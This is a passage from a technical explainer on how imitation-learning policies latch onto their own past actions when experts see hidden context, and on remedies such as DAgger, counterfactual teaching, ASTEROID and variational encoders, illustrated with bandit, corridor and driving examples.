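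Similar reversals occur in larger systems, though not always because of hidden context. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprints results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 versus 0.989. When it drove, it did worse on every measure, averaging 6.5 collisions versus 3.4.

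A network's accuracy on expert episodes can be a poor guide to its accuracy on its own episodes. In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to type a seven-digit password on buttons that moved between episodes, so it had to remember how many it had pressed. When a training objective was added that rewarded the network for representing this number, the network tracked it better on unseen expert episodes. On the network's own episodes, however, its accuracy at tracking the number fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

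### Tests on the policy's own episodes

The most direct test is to run the policy in episodes where the tester knows θ and compare its actions with an informed expert's at each step. A working imitator starts out uncertain and gets closer to the expert as evidence accumulates. A latched policy does not improve, or improves only in episodes where its first guess was right. Averaging over all episodes can hide this split, so it helps to group them by first action and context. If the first action still predicts success hundreds of steps later, despite plenty of evidence from the environment since then, the policy has probably latched.

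A tester can also insert an action into the history. In the bandit, if someone else picks an arm at random and the result has not yet arrived, the cloned policy is twice as likely as the interventional policy to pull that arm next. This comparison is harder to interpret for a car, because its current speed limits its next speed whatever the weather, so the tester would have to compare histories that end in the same physical state.

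*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) describes a larger test built from Waymo's driving recordings. A "copycat" is a policy that extrapolates its own past actions. The test kept the first second of each scene and added new destinations that required turning, changing lanes or driving straight on. A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the expanded set.

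That drop exaggerates the copying, because the planner followed the most probable of its six predicted paths without using the destination to choose among them. When Zhou and colleagues had it choose the path that ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 31% of cases. Some of the remaining drop may be due to harder or rarer manoeuvres. A version with added reinforcement learning succeeded in 50% of cases, but it also collided and left the road more often.

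For robots with continuous movements, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) use an action-predictability ratio in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. They train a small network to predict each action from the previous action alone, once on expert demonstrations and once on the policy's own episodes. The ratio is the error on the expert's actions divided by the error on the policy's actions. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are, which suggests that the policy is copying its own previous actions.

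The ratio can miss self-delusion. A bandit policy that has settled on a wrong arm pulls it 60% of the time, as often as the expert pulls the good one. Its actions are as predictable as the expert's, so its ratio is about 1 even though it is almost always wrong about the context. A correct imitator may score below 1 early in an episode because it is still uncertain and switches between actions. The ratio helps find repetitive behaviour, but the tester also needs to know whether the behaviour suits the context.

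### Faults with similar symptoms

Compounding error begins when an imitator makes a small mistake and reaches a state that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger mistakes. This can happen even when the imitator and the expert see the same things. Demonstrations that cover more states reduce the error.

Swamy treats latching as a severe case of the same mismatch between training and deployment, since an imitator without the context is bound to make early mistakes. Vuorio and colleagues call the two problems qualitatively different. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the distinction matters when choosing a fix, because even unlimited expert demonstrations don't remove self-delusion. One way to tell the problems apart is to train a second imitator that receives θ. If it succeeds where the first fails, and the context does leave a trace, self-delusion is the likely cause.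 If both fail in the same way, compounding error is more likely.

De Haan and colleagues study causal confusion, which occurs when the imitator can see everything it needs but relies on the wrong part of it. In their example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light learns to brake when it is on, while one that cannot see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

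"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced the effect of a misleading input by adding the previous action to the policy's input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, this improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in play. Hiding the misleading input fixes this problem, but it would not supply information the policy is missing, such as a weather forecast that a car needs.

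Noise that the expert cannot see causes a different problem. In Swamy's example, a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight while a steady wind pushes it off course. An imitator may learn the resulting swerves as if the pilot had intended them. The wind persists from one action to the next, as a hidden context does, but the pilot's actions reveal no private knowledge of it.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Do more demonstrations of the same kind help? | Distinguishing test |
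|---|---|---|---|
| Self-delusion | The imitator takes its own actions as evidence about θ | No | Giving it θ removes the failure |
| Compounding error | Small mistakes lead to states the expert never visited | Yes, if they cover more states | The failure remains when it has θ |
| Causal confusion | It relies on a by-product of the expert's action | Sometimes | Hiding the by-product improves behaviour |
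| Noise unseen by the expert | It copies disturbances as if the expert intended them | No | It reproduces deviations the expert was trying to avoid |

### How common latching is in current robots

Swamy and colleagues list reports of latching in cloned driving policies from 2006 to 2019, involving steering, braking and acceleration. Results from recent robots are more mixed, partly because their policies work differently. Many are now diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions, while older regression policies output a single best estimate.

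Torne and colleagues compared regression and diffusion policies on three simulated manipulation tasks. The regression policies had predictability ratios above 1, as expected under the copycat account. The diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, and their actions depended on earlier ones 10 to 100 times more weakly than the expert's did. Training the diffusion policies to reproduce past actions as well as future ones brought their ratios closer to the expert's and raised their success rates.

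That remedy makes sense when the hidden fact is the demonstrator's style, though it looks like the opposite of the interventional rule. Suppose half the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The environment's response never reveals which style is in use, so a strictly interventional belief would stay at 50/50 and the robot could keep switching sides. The robot should instead treat its own first move as deciding the style, since either side works as long as it commits to one. The interventional rule is for facts about the world that the robot's choice cannot change.

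Sobol Mark and colleagues found that predicting longer blocks of future actions makes a policy less dependent on accidental patterns in its history. On the password task, they estimated the number of buttons pressed from the network's internal features. The error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own episodes as on expert episodes when the policy predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high when it predicted 50.

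On real robots, adding a plain history still lowered success in two of the four tasks, from 11% to 0% when searching drawers for a key and from 40% to 25% when moving two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl. Success rose from 0% to 5% when swapping mugs and from 6.5% to 21% on a stacking puzzle. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as though replaying a demonstration.

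Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. With enough data and a suitable network, long histories often did little harm, and they helped in tasks that required memory. The team also achieved a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task with a plain history and 100 demonstrations, though on a different robot. The network design that Torne and colleagues used performed poorly in many of the 2026 tests, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism.

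When Agarwal and colleagues' long-history policies failed, memory was rarely the cause. In one task, a robot had to push a block to the centre of a table and then return it to the side it came from. With few demonstrations, long-history policies often failed to push the block properly, but those that pushed it properly usually remembered the correct side. In another task, lengthening the history improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered task success, which suggests overfitting followed by compounding error. The researchers caution that this comparison used a single training run per setting.

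These studies give little evidence about how common self-delusion is. The robots mostly had to remember things their own cameras had seen, such as where a block started, so the demonstrator had no private knowledge of them. More data can solve this kind of memory problem. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that a policy using a plain history eventually matched their specialised method on the mug task as they added demonstrations. A trainer who sees latching in a modern robot should probably suspect limited data or the network design first, unless the operators knew something the cameras never recorded.

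### Asking for a goal or a high return

The same error can enter before the policy has acted at all, through a request for a particular outcome, such as the early arrival in the earlier driving example. A sequence model that conditions on the requested outcome g draws its first action from

```
P(a | g)  =  Σ_θ  P(θ | g) · P(a | θ, g)
```

The false evidence comes from using P(θ | g) where p(θ) is correct. Suppose 20% of the recorded trips are icy, and 70% of dry trips and 10% of icy trips arrive early. Then only 0.02 / 0.58, or 3.4%, of the early trips are icy.

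This false evidence weakens the model's response to real evidence. When the model starts from a 3.4% probability of ice, a slip at speed raises that probability only to 26%, instead of 71%. These figures ignore any effect of the slip on the arrival time. This happens even if the model correctly ignores its own past speeds. If it also treats them as evidence, the two errors add up.

Goals do not always cause this problem. If a dispatcher assigned each destination without regard to the weather, the destination gives no information about ice, and p(θ | g) equals p(θ). If drivers chose mountain routes only when the forecast was dry, the cloned policy can wrongly treat a request for a mountain route as evidence that the road is free of ice. Goals that engineers label afterwards, based on where each episode ended, need particular care because the hidden context may have affected where it ended.

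If the recordings can be matched with weather records, a trainer can check whether the requested outcome is correlated with the weather by comparing how often each weather condition occurs among episodes with that outcome and among all episodes. In deployment, the trainer can raise the requested return and measure the return the policy achieves in each condition separately. If higher requests make the car drive faster on ice and crash more often, while the average return still improves because most roads are dry, the policy is probably wrongly treating a high request as evidence of dry roads.

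## Training with an expert who can be asked for labels

The most direct way to learn the interventional policy is to ask an expert who knows θ for labels during training. As shown earlier, the expert's labels for the learner's own histories follow the interventional policy's distribution, so the learner only has to predict them.

The methods below all rely on this, but they differ in where the histories come from and in how many consecutive steps the expert labels. The number of steps affects whether the learner keeps to a guess long enough to test it.

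### Counterfactual teaching

In counterfactual teaching, the scheme of Ortega and colleagues, a training episode runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a context θ from p(θ), sets the environment to it, and shows it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. The learner reads its history and gives each action a probability.
3. The learner samples its own action from those probabilities.
4. The expert names the action it would take at this point. The learner pays the log-loss on that answer.
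5. The program discards the expert's answer, carries out the learner's action, and adds the action and its result to the history. It then returns to step 2.

In the five-armed bandit, suppose arm 1 is good. The learner gives arm 3 a probability of 40% and arm 1 25%, then samples arm 3. The expert answers "arm 1", so the loss is 2 bits. The learner still pulls arm 3, and only that pull and its result enter the history. The loss would have been the same if the learner had sampled any other arm.

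Training changes a network by following gradients, which measure how each parameter affects the loss. Ortega and colleagues require the gradients to stop at the sampled action. Otherwise the network could also reduce its loss by steering towards situations where the expert is easy to predict. A network that drives a car might learn to pull over, because the expert's next action in a parked car is usually easy to predict. Sampling from a short list of actions blocks the gradient automatically, but common sampling methods for continuous actions let it through, so the programmer has to block it.

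The learner can also predict each result, with a log-loss on the actual result. Ortega and colleagues call this factual teaching and suggest that a trainer who only wants a policy may be able to leave it out.

### DAgger runs the same loop for another reason

DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), is an older and very similar method. In the first round, the expert drives and the learner trains on the recordings. In each later round, the learner drives, the expert labels every state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far.

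DAgger was designed to address the problem of unfamiliar states. A clone that errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. DAgger's bound on the extra loss grows as uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1u.

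Without hidden context, better models and more demonstrations could in principle replace queries to the expert. The right action in a given state is the same whether the expert or the clone reached it, so a clone that predicted the expert perfectly in every state would need no corrections.

Hidden context removes that option because the right answer after a history depends on whether the expert or the learner produced that history. After a failed pull in the bandit, for example, the probability of repeating it is 26.7% in the expert's recordings but should be 13.8% in the learner's own episodes. Ortega and colleagues therefore conclude that the learner must ask the expert for answers, no matter how expressive the model is or how much data there is. Access to the environment can sometimes replace these queries, as the reward-matching bound below shows.

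DAgger's usual first round causes a problem here because the expert chose the actions in that round's histories. Suppose the pool holds equal numbers of bandit episodes from the expert and from a learner that pulls at random. After a failed pull of arm 3, 19.1% of the pooled labels are arm 3 again, which is between the two correct figures. With nine learner rounds for each expert round, the figure falls to 14.8%, so the error fades slowly.

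The trainer can avoid this problem by starting from an untrained learner or by dropping the first round from the pool later. The trainer can also mark who chose each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed symbol and the same symbol set by intervention as two different symbols. The model then has more to learn, since three binary symbols can form 8 histories without marks and 64 with them.

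### What the learner loses in the long run

DAgger's bound leaves a difficulty. Early in an episode the history does not reveal θ, so no learner can predict the expert perfectly and ε cannot reach zero. Swamy and colleagues therefore studied errors that shrink as the episode goes on. They bounded the imitation gap per step as the episode length T grows without limit:

```
gap  =  lim (1/T) · [ J(π_E) − J(π) ]        J = average return

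Expert labels the learner's histories:    gap  ≤  H · ε_on(∞)
Cloning on the expert's histories:        gap  ≤  Σ_t [ ε_off(t) + δ_off(t) ]
Matching the expert's rewards:            gap  ≤  ε_rew(∞)
```

Each ε is the largest average difference that a chosen set of scoring functions can find between learner and expert at step t:

- ε_on(t) compares their actions on the learner's own histories.
- ε_off(t) compares their actions on the expert's histories.
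- ε_rew(t) compares reward-like scores from the learner's episodes with those from the expert's, which requires an environment but no answers from the expert.

The symbol ∞ marks the long-run level of an error. δ_off(t) is the error from scoring actions by the history when their true value depends on θ. H, the recovery constant, bounds how much one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over afterwards. Taken literally, the paper's definitions make the first two bounds twice as large, but this does not affect the comparison.

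Suppose a learner's error is 0.1 at each of the first ten steps and zero afterwards, and ignore δ_off. If that error is ε_on, the gap is zero, because only the long-run level counts. If it is ε_off, the bound is 1, which is half the largest possible gap when rewards lie between −1 and 1. An early error can reduce a clone's reward at every later step, because it may lead to histories on which nobody has checked the clone's behaviour.

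The first two assumptions are that the learner can eventually infer from the history whatever matters about θ, and that the available policies include one whose errors go to zero over time. Swamy and colleagues prove that both hold for the bandit if the learner keeps pulling every arm. The share of each arm's pulls that give a plus sign then converges, and it is highest for the good arm.

Mistakes must also be recoverable. A wrong pull in the bandit loses at most one reward, so H is 1. A car that leaves the road may lose the reward for the rest of the trip, in which case H grows with T and the first bound guarantees nothing useful. Even with a small H, the theorem allows any finite number of early mistakes, so it gives no reliable guarantee for training with 20-step episodes.

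Swamy and colleagues show that the cloning bound can be tight, using the example of a walk along a cliff edge. While on the expert's path, the learner falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and after a fall it earns no more reward. By step 99 the probability of this error has dropped to 1%, but the learner has a 99% chance of having fallen. Over a long walk, the learner's error on the expert's path approaches zero, but it still loses almost all the reward.

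The published proof adds up the falls as if the learner could fall repeatedly, and so gets an infinite gap, which is impossible with bounded rewards. The qualitative point still holds, but the example contains no hidden context, so it demonstrates compounding error. A fall is also irreversible, so the bound for an expert who answers queries would not help there either.

### Collecting the histories in advance

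In counterfactual teaching, the learner has to produce new histories throughout training. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, collect these histories beforehand. For each training example, they draw a task, record some interactions with it, pick a separate query state, and look up the best action there. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which uses the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict that action from the interactions and the query state.

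When the model faces a new task, it starts with no interactions, samples its actions from its own predictions, and adds each finished episode to its input. In one test, Lee and colleagues trained it on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards, using up to 500 random pulls per example. It explored about as well as algorithms designed to explore, although nobody had trained it to do so. Lee and colleagues also prove that the model performs posterior sampling under certain conditions.

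*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places DPT in a general framework. What a model learns usually depends on the algorithm that collected the histories, but with DPT's labels it does not, because β again cancels. This requires a collector who cannot see θ. Lee and colleagues list expert demonstrations as one possible source of interactions, but a model trained on those would learn the observational belief, which is right only if a user later gives it an expert's recordings as input.

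The collected histories must also cover those the model will encounter. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, consider this requirement DPT's main weakness, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A five-armed bandit with two possible results has 10²⁰ histories of 20 pulls. A network can still be trained on that bandit because the order of the pulls is irrelevant, but robot tasks are harder. Random movements rarely bring a robot to a place where it could learn anything, so most histories contain no evidence about θ. When Poddar and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot search for a hidden goal, DPT's success rate was close to zero.

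### ASTEROID

Poddar and colleagues' own method, ASTEROID, appeared in October 2026. It goes back to histories from the learner, but asks the expert for whole episodes instead of single actions. The basic version is for a context that stays fixed over several attempts at a task:

1. Train a first student on the expert's episodes, with no earlier attempts in its input.
2. In round k, draw a context and let the current student make k attempts in it.
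3. Run the expert for one episode in the same context.
4. For each step of the expert's episode, store the student's attempts and the expert's episode so far as the input, and the expert's next action as the label.
5. Train the next student on everything stored so far, and begin round k + 1.

In a simple example, one of three doors leads to a reward, and only the expert sees which. The first student has seen the expert choose each door equally often, so it picks one at random and succeeds a third of the time. In round 1, its attempts become inputs for training the next student, and the expert's episodes in the same contexts provide the labels. After a failure at door A, the expert goes to B or C, each half the time. After a success, the expert goes to the same door. By learning this rule, the next student learns to search, although the expert never does, and its second attempt succeeds with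 probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Round 2 adds histories with two failures, after which the expert always goes to the remaining door, so a student trained on them always succeeds by its third attempt.

The number of attempts rises gradually because a student can only use histories up to the length it trained on. A student that remembers only one attempt would forget its first failure and might try that door again, filling the training data with repeated mistakes that a fully trained student would not make.

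#### Why errors grow more slowly

Poddar and colleagues measure how far a student's choice of context in each episode departs from posterior sampling. Suppose an offline learner's departure is at most ε on histories generated by posterior sampling. By episode k, its earlier departures may have led to different histories, so its departure can be as large as kε. The total over K episodes is at most εK(K + 1)/2, which grows as εK². A student that trains on its own histories avoids this mismatch, and its total is εK if its average departure on them is ε.

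With an error of 1% over 40 episodes, the two limits are 8.2 and 0.4, where a single episode can be worth at most 1. The 8.2 is an upper limit, and Poddar and colleagues give no example of an offline learner reaching it. Their proof also assumes that a wrong choice does no harm beyond the episode in which the student makes it.

#### Results

The tests covered eleven environments, including grid searches, mazes, object search in simulated homes, and robot arms with limited sensing. For the same number of attempts, ASTEROID achieved about twice the return of the comparison methods, and it needed up to 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. In one task, where an arm had to find and lift a cube using only touch and a record of its last action, ASTEROID succeeded in about 92% of episodes and cloning in about 48%. In a 5 × 5 grid, however, reinforcement learning was also competitive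 at searching, so the advantage depends on the size of the problem.

The team then trained a policy in simulation and moved it to a real arm with its cameras off. The arm had to find a cube within a 10 cm by 2 cm area by closing its gripper in different places. ASTEROID raised the success rate by 40% over cloning, but each method had only ten trials.

They also compared ASTEROID with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote short programs to control a simulated arm that had to find a peg with a wrist camera and insert it. ASTEROID succeeded in about 78% of episodes and Claude in about 50%. The result is weak evidence about which explores better in general, because ASTEROID had trained on roughly 16,000 episodes of that task, whereas Claude's setup used three demonstrations.

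The student's performance depends on how closely training matches deployment. In a navigation task with training goals 0.7 units from the start, the student's normalised return was 0.99 for new goals at that distance and 0.41 for goals 1.0 units away.

Poddar and colleagues keep only the expert episodes that succeed, which could also bias the beliefs the student learns. If an expert lifts a cube in 95% of episodes when the cube is in the centre and 60% when it is near an edge, the filter makes central positions look more common than they are, and the student will search the centre too often.

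### Switching between guesses or keeping to one

Poddar and colleagues argue that DAgger fails under hidden context when evidence about that context lies several steps away. They say that labels for single steps produce a learner that picks a new goal at every step. In their experiments, DAgger did worse than plain behavioral cloning.

The corridor example shows that the argument is sound, even for a learner with a memory. Suppose each end is ten steps away, the goal is equally likely to be at either, and the learner finds out which only when it reaches one. Between the ends, half of the expert's answers are "left" and half are "right", so the learner still takes each step at random. It needs 100 steps on average to reach an end, while a learner that picks a direction and keeps going needs ten. In a 20-step episode, the random learner reaches an end only 5% of the time.

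This behaviour comes from the interventional policy itself. Nothing in the middle of the corridor changes the 50/50 belief, and the policy in effect draws a new context at every step. Any method that learned the policy exactly would also wander.

A cloned policy walks straight to one end. After a step to the right, it treats that step as the expert's, infers with certainty that the goal is on the right, and continues. This self-delusion makes it commit to one direction, which is a disadvantage if that end is empty. An empty end, like the frog, never occurs in the expert's recordings.

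#### How ASTEROID commits

ASTEROID combines the two treatments. During training, earlier attempts in the input come from the student, while the steps of the current episode come from the expert. When the trained student acts, it therefore treats its steps in the current episode as if an expert had chosen them, and learns from earlier episodes only through their results. If h stands for the completed episodes and k runs over the earlier steps of the current one, the weights on each context are:

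```
Labels for single steps:    p(θ | h) · Π_k  p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, θ)
ASTEROID:                   p(θ | h) · Π_k  π_E(a_k | s_k, θ) · p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, θ)
One draw per episode:       p(θ | h) · Π_k  π_E(a_k | s_k, θ)
```

The factor π_E(a_k | s_k, θ), which causes self-delusion in a cloned policy, is what makes the student keep to a guess.

The last line describes the student in Poddar and colleagues' proofs. It draws a context at the start of each episode and follows the expert's policy for that context to the end. Its actions can reveal which context it drew, but they give no evidence about which context is real. In the corridor, this student and ASTEROID behave alike because neither receives evidence about the real context before the end.

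They differ when evidence arrives during the episode. Suppose a car makes several trips on the same road and slips while driving fast on the first. With the earlier figures, an ASTEROID student would assign ice a probability of 22% immediately after the slip, as the cloned policy does. Once the next trip begins, the first counts as an earlier episode and the probability rises to 71%. A car that had drawn "dry" and kept to it would not respond to the slip until the next trip. If there is only one trip, keeping to the first draw amounts to latching.

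Poddar and colleagues have a second version for tasks with a single episode. The student acts until a random moment, then the expert takes over and its steps provide the labels. As published, the algorithm does not mark the takeover in the input, so the network often cannot distinguish the student's steps from the expert's. Its beliefs should then fall between the interventional and observational ones, like the 19.1% in the pooled bandit data.

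This probably matters little when a robot searches for a cube. The expert rarely closes its gripper on nothing, so the network can infer from an empty grasp that the student was in control. A slip on the road is weaker evidence, because experts slip too.

#### When redrawing is harmless

Redrawing the context at every step does no harm if a single action can test a guess. In a bandit problem, each pull produces a result, and Ortega and colleagues' interventional policy found the good arm while redrawing at every pull. Redrawing also does no harm while the right action is the same in every plausible context, as when every possible goal lies beyond the same door. When evidence arrives continuously, redrawing is better than committing to one guess because the policy can respond to new evidence immediately.

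Problems arise when testing a guess takes many steps and the steps for one guess undo those for another. For example, if three doors lie in different directions, each five steps away, an agent that considers them equally likely and picks one independently at each step has only a 1 in 81 chance of picking the same door five times in a row.

The formulas suggest a way for the learner to commit to a plan without treating its own past actions as evidence about the hidden context. The expert could label each history with a block of the next ten actions it would take, and the learner could carry out the whole block before choosing again. The learner would still learn from the effects of its actions, and it would reach the end of the corridor. The block should be about as long as a test takes, since the learner cannot react to evidence partway through a block. None of the experiments above tried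 this.

### Who can answer, and how often

The best experts to query are often programs. For navigation, Poddar and colleagues used shortest-path planners, which need almost no compute. For the peg task, they trained an expert that receives the exact positions of the peg and the hole. It reached over 90% success in about eight hours, while reinforcement learning from the wrist camera alone took more than four days to reach about 10%. Training an informed expert and then querying it was therefore much faster than training the uninformed policy directly.

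ASTEROID used between 5,000 and 24,000 expert episodes per task. At 20 seconds per episode, the largest set would take a person more than 130 hours. DAgger requires the expert to label every step the learner takes, which is manageable for a program but tedious for a person.

The multi-attempt version of ASTEROID can also use existing recordings as the expert's episodes if the trainer knows the context of each recording and can place the student in the same context. Matching old trips with weather records would identify the context, and a simulator with adjustable road conditions could reproduce it.

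In principle, people can label histories they did not create, and they do not have to read them in full, because the label comes from π_E(a | s, θ), which depends only on the current state and the context. For example, a driver could look at a paused scene, along with the car's speed and the weather forecast, and say whether to brake. The labeller should answer as a driver who knows the context would. Suggesting a brake test because the learner has no information about the ice may be better advice, but the learner would then be copying a different policy.

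Continuous steering is harder to label, because a driver steers partly by feeling how the car responds, and a labeller's steering has no effect on the car. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for steering in a racing game, though they did not design the experiment to test hidden context. Poddar and colleagues added random noise to a simulated expert's actions and saw no loss of performance, but people also make systematic errors, such as always reacting late.

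Letting the person take over the controls solves the problem of missing feedback. Poddar and colleagues compare their takeovers to those in HG-DAgger, a 2019 method for human experts. The program should choose at random when the person takes over, as ASTEROID does. If people choose for themselves, they may step in mostly on icy roads, like the safety driver described earlier, and the labels will come disproportionately from icy trips. The episode should also end with the person still in control, or the log should mark which steps the person controlled.

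## Training with access to the environment but not to the expert

Sometimes the expert is no longer available, but the imitator has recordings of the expert and access to a simulator or test track. Vuorio and colleagues designed their method for this situation. They train one network on the imitator's own episodes to infer the context from the effects of actions, and another on the recordings to imitate what the expert does in each context.

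### The variational method, step by step

The method uses three networks. An encoder takes a history and outputs a belief about z, a vector that stands in for the hidden context θ. A decoder predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z. A policy chooses an action from the current state and z. The encoder never receives θ, so z comes to represent whatever information helps the decoder predict the next state.

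Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a context from p(θ), run a policy that cannot see it, and store the episode.
2. Train the encoder and decoder on the stored episodes to predict each next state.
3. Run the encoder over the expert's recordings to infer a z for each one.
4. Train the policy to predict the expert's recorded actions from the state and the inferred z.

In the driving example, the car first makes its own trips, from which the encoder learns that slips and long stopping distances go together. The encoder then processes the human drivers' trips and gives those with slips a different z from those without. The policy learns that drivers go slowly when z has the value for slippery roads.

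At deployment the car has no recordings, so it starts from a prior belief about z. It acts on that belief, observes the result, updates the belief with the encoder, and acts again.

### The two objectives

Training the encoder and decoder means making the stored episodes as probable as possible under the model. The exact probability of an episode requires a sum over every possible z, which is too expensive. Variational inference replaces it with the evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability and equals it when the encoder's belief is exactly right. For an episode τ that a blind policy β produced, the bound is:

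```
log p(τ)  ≥  E [ log p(z) − log q(z | τ)
                 + Σ_t log β(a_t | h_t)
                 + Σ_t log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, z) ]        z drawn from q(z | τ)
```

On average, the first line penalizes moving the belief q away from the prior p(z). The last line rewards accurate predictions of the next state. The middle line contains neither the encoder's parameters nor the decoder's, so the trainer can drop it. The blind policy's probabilities cancel here, as they did earlier.

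A deployed imitator must infer z while the episode is still running, so Vuorio and colleagues train on a step-by-step version. The second objective is the cloning loss:

```
Encoder and decoder, on the imitator's episodes: maximise
  Σ_t  E[ log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, z) ]  −  λ · KL( q(z | h_t) ‖ q(z | h_{t−1}) )

Policy, on the expert's recordings: maximise
  Σ_t  E[ log π(a_t | s_t, z) ]                z drawn from q(z | recording)
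```

KL is the relative entropy between two beliefs, which is zero when they are the same. The previous belief serves as the prior because it already contains all the earlier evidence, so only the new evidence is needed to update it by Bayes' rule. If the prior stayed fixed at its initial value, the KL term would penalize the encoder at every step for everything it had learned. With the moving prior, the term penalizes only changes in the belief, so there is no penalty for continuing to believe in ice that the car identified long ago. The first prior is a standard normal distribution in each dimension of z. The weight λ scales the penalty, and Vuorio and colleagues used 0.001 in the bandit and 1 in the control tasks.

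### Choices that matter

The cloning loss must update only the policy. The encoder reads past actions as part of the history, and in the recordings those actions reveal θ. If the cloning loss also updated the encoder, the encoder would learn to infer the context from the expert's actions, which would produce the observational policy again. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, a 2026 paper on adapting to hidden dynamics, the policy's loss does update a similar encoder. This is safe because the policy in that paper learns from rewards rather than by copying an informed expert.

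*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) keeps the encoder frozen while the policy trains, as it should be in cloning too. However, it also trains z to reconstruct recent states and actions. Using that extra loss in cloning would store past actions in z, where the policy could use them.

Vuorio and colleagues use the imitator itself to explore, acting on its current belief. This avoids training a separate explorer and trains the encoder on the kind of episode it will process in use. Any other policy also works if it has no access to θ and takes sufficiently varied actions. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) trains its encoder on random episodes and ignores the order of the transitions. Ignoring the order loses no information when the context is fixed, because the interventional belief is a product over transitions,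 which does not depend on their order.

The encoder must also process the expert's recordings, so the exploration should cover what the expert does. An encoder trained only on slow driving in a car park can't be relied on to interpret a motorway trip.

In principle, the imitator draws z from its belief at each step (posterior sampling). Vuorio and colleagues instead gave the policy the mean of the belief and found little difference. The mean could still cause trouble when contexts are distinct, because a z halfway between "engines normal" and "engines swapped" may not correspond to any real spacecraft.

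Training the decoder to predict several steps ahead helped in the control tasks. One probable reason is that a hidden context may change a single step very little, while its effect over several steps is easier to separate from noise.

The basic algorithm infers z from a whole recording and uses that value at every step. In the control tasks, Vuorio and colleagues got better results by giving the policy the z inferred from only the recording up to the current step. This exposes the policy to the uncertain beliefs it will have early in a real episode, but it can also reintroduce self-delusion.

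In the bandit, the belief about z after one failed pull of arm 3 differs from the belief after any other first pull, so it identifies that pull and its outcome. In the recordings, the expert pulls arm 3 again in 26.7% of those cases. A policy trained to predict the expert's actions from this belief therefore repeats its own failed pulls at that rate instead of the correct 13.8%, because cloning brings back the evidence from the action that the encoder had left out.

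Inferring z from the whole recording avoids this if the recording's outcomes identify the context. Over 100 expert pulls, the outcomes usually favour the good arm by more than a billion to one.

Driving is harder because a skilled expert prevents the events that would reveal the context. Suppose a slow car never slips, and each recorded trip has ten stretches. The expert drives all ten slowly on 35% of icy trips and almost never on dry ones. The outcomes of these all-slow trips give no evidence about ice, so the encoder leaves the probability of ice at 20%. But nearly all the trips it labels 20% are icy, so the policy learns to go slowly at that probability. The deployed car starts at 20% and goes slowly, so it gets no evidence about ice and stays slow even on a dry road.

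A separate encoder for the recordings could fix this by using the expert's actions as evidence about the hidden context, which is legitimate because the expert chose them. The deployed car would keep the encoder that doesn't use actions as evidence. Vuorio and colleagues use two encoders this way in the variant of their method that learns from recordings alone, but not when an environment is available.

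### The bandit and three control tasks

The five-armed bandit is the clearest test because the correct policy can be calculated. Each episode lasted 100 pulls, and Vuorio and colleagues averaged results over ten training runs with different random seeds. The variational imitator closely matched the calculated interventional policy, both on the expert's episodes and on its own, so it came to behave like the expert as each episode went on. It needed the exploration episodes and more training iterations than naive cloning.

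Vuorio and colleagues used the control tasks to test the method where no exact answer is available. They made each task noisy so that the expert's actions would reveal more about the context than the environment did.

| Task | Hidden context | Added noise | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, landing a spacecraft | Whether the left and right engine controls are swapped | 15% of actions replaced at random | 500 |
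| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Target speed | The too-fast or too-slow signal is random 20% of the time | 1,000 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Position of the goal | Errors in the observed distance and direction to the goal | 200 |

In each task, a clone can mistakenly treat its own past actions as evidence about the hidden context. The lander's expert often fires the same engine several times in a row to correct its tilt, so a clone that guesses the wrong engine tends to keep firing it. The HalfCheetah expert moves smoothly towards the target speed, so a clone that happens to start speeding up or slowing down may continue doing so. The Ant expert sets off directly for the goal, so its direction of travel indicates the goal better than the noisy observations do.

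Naive cloning did much worse than an imitator that received θ. In experiments with five or six runs per method, DAgger quickly approached the informed imitator's performance in all three tasks. The variational imitator matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third.

Ant appears to be the harder case. A single observation cannot reveal the goal's direction, so the imitator may set off the wrong way, and the recordings never show an expert turning back. DAgger does provide expert labels for that situation. The variational method removes false evidence about the context, but it doesn't help with states the expert never visited.

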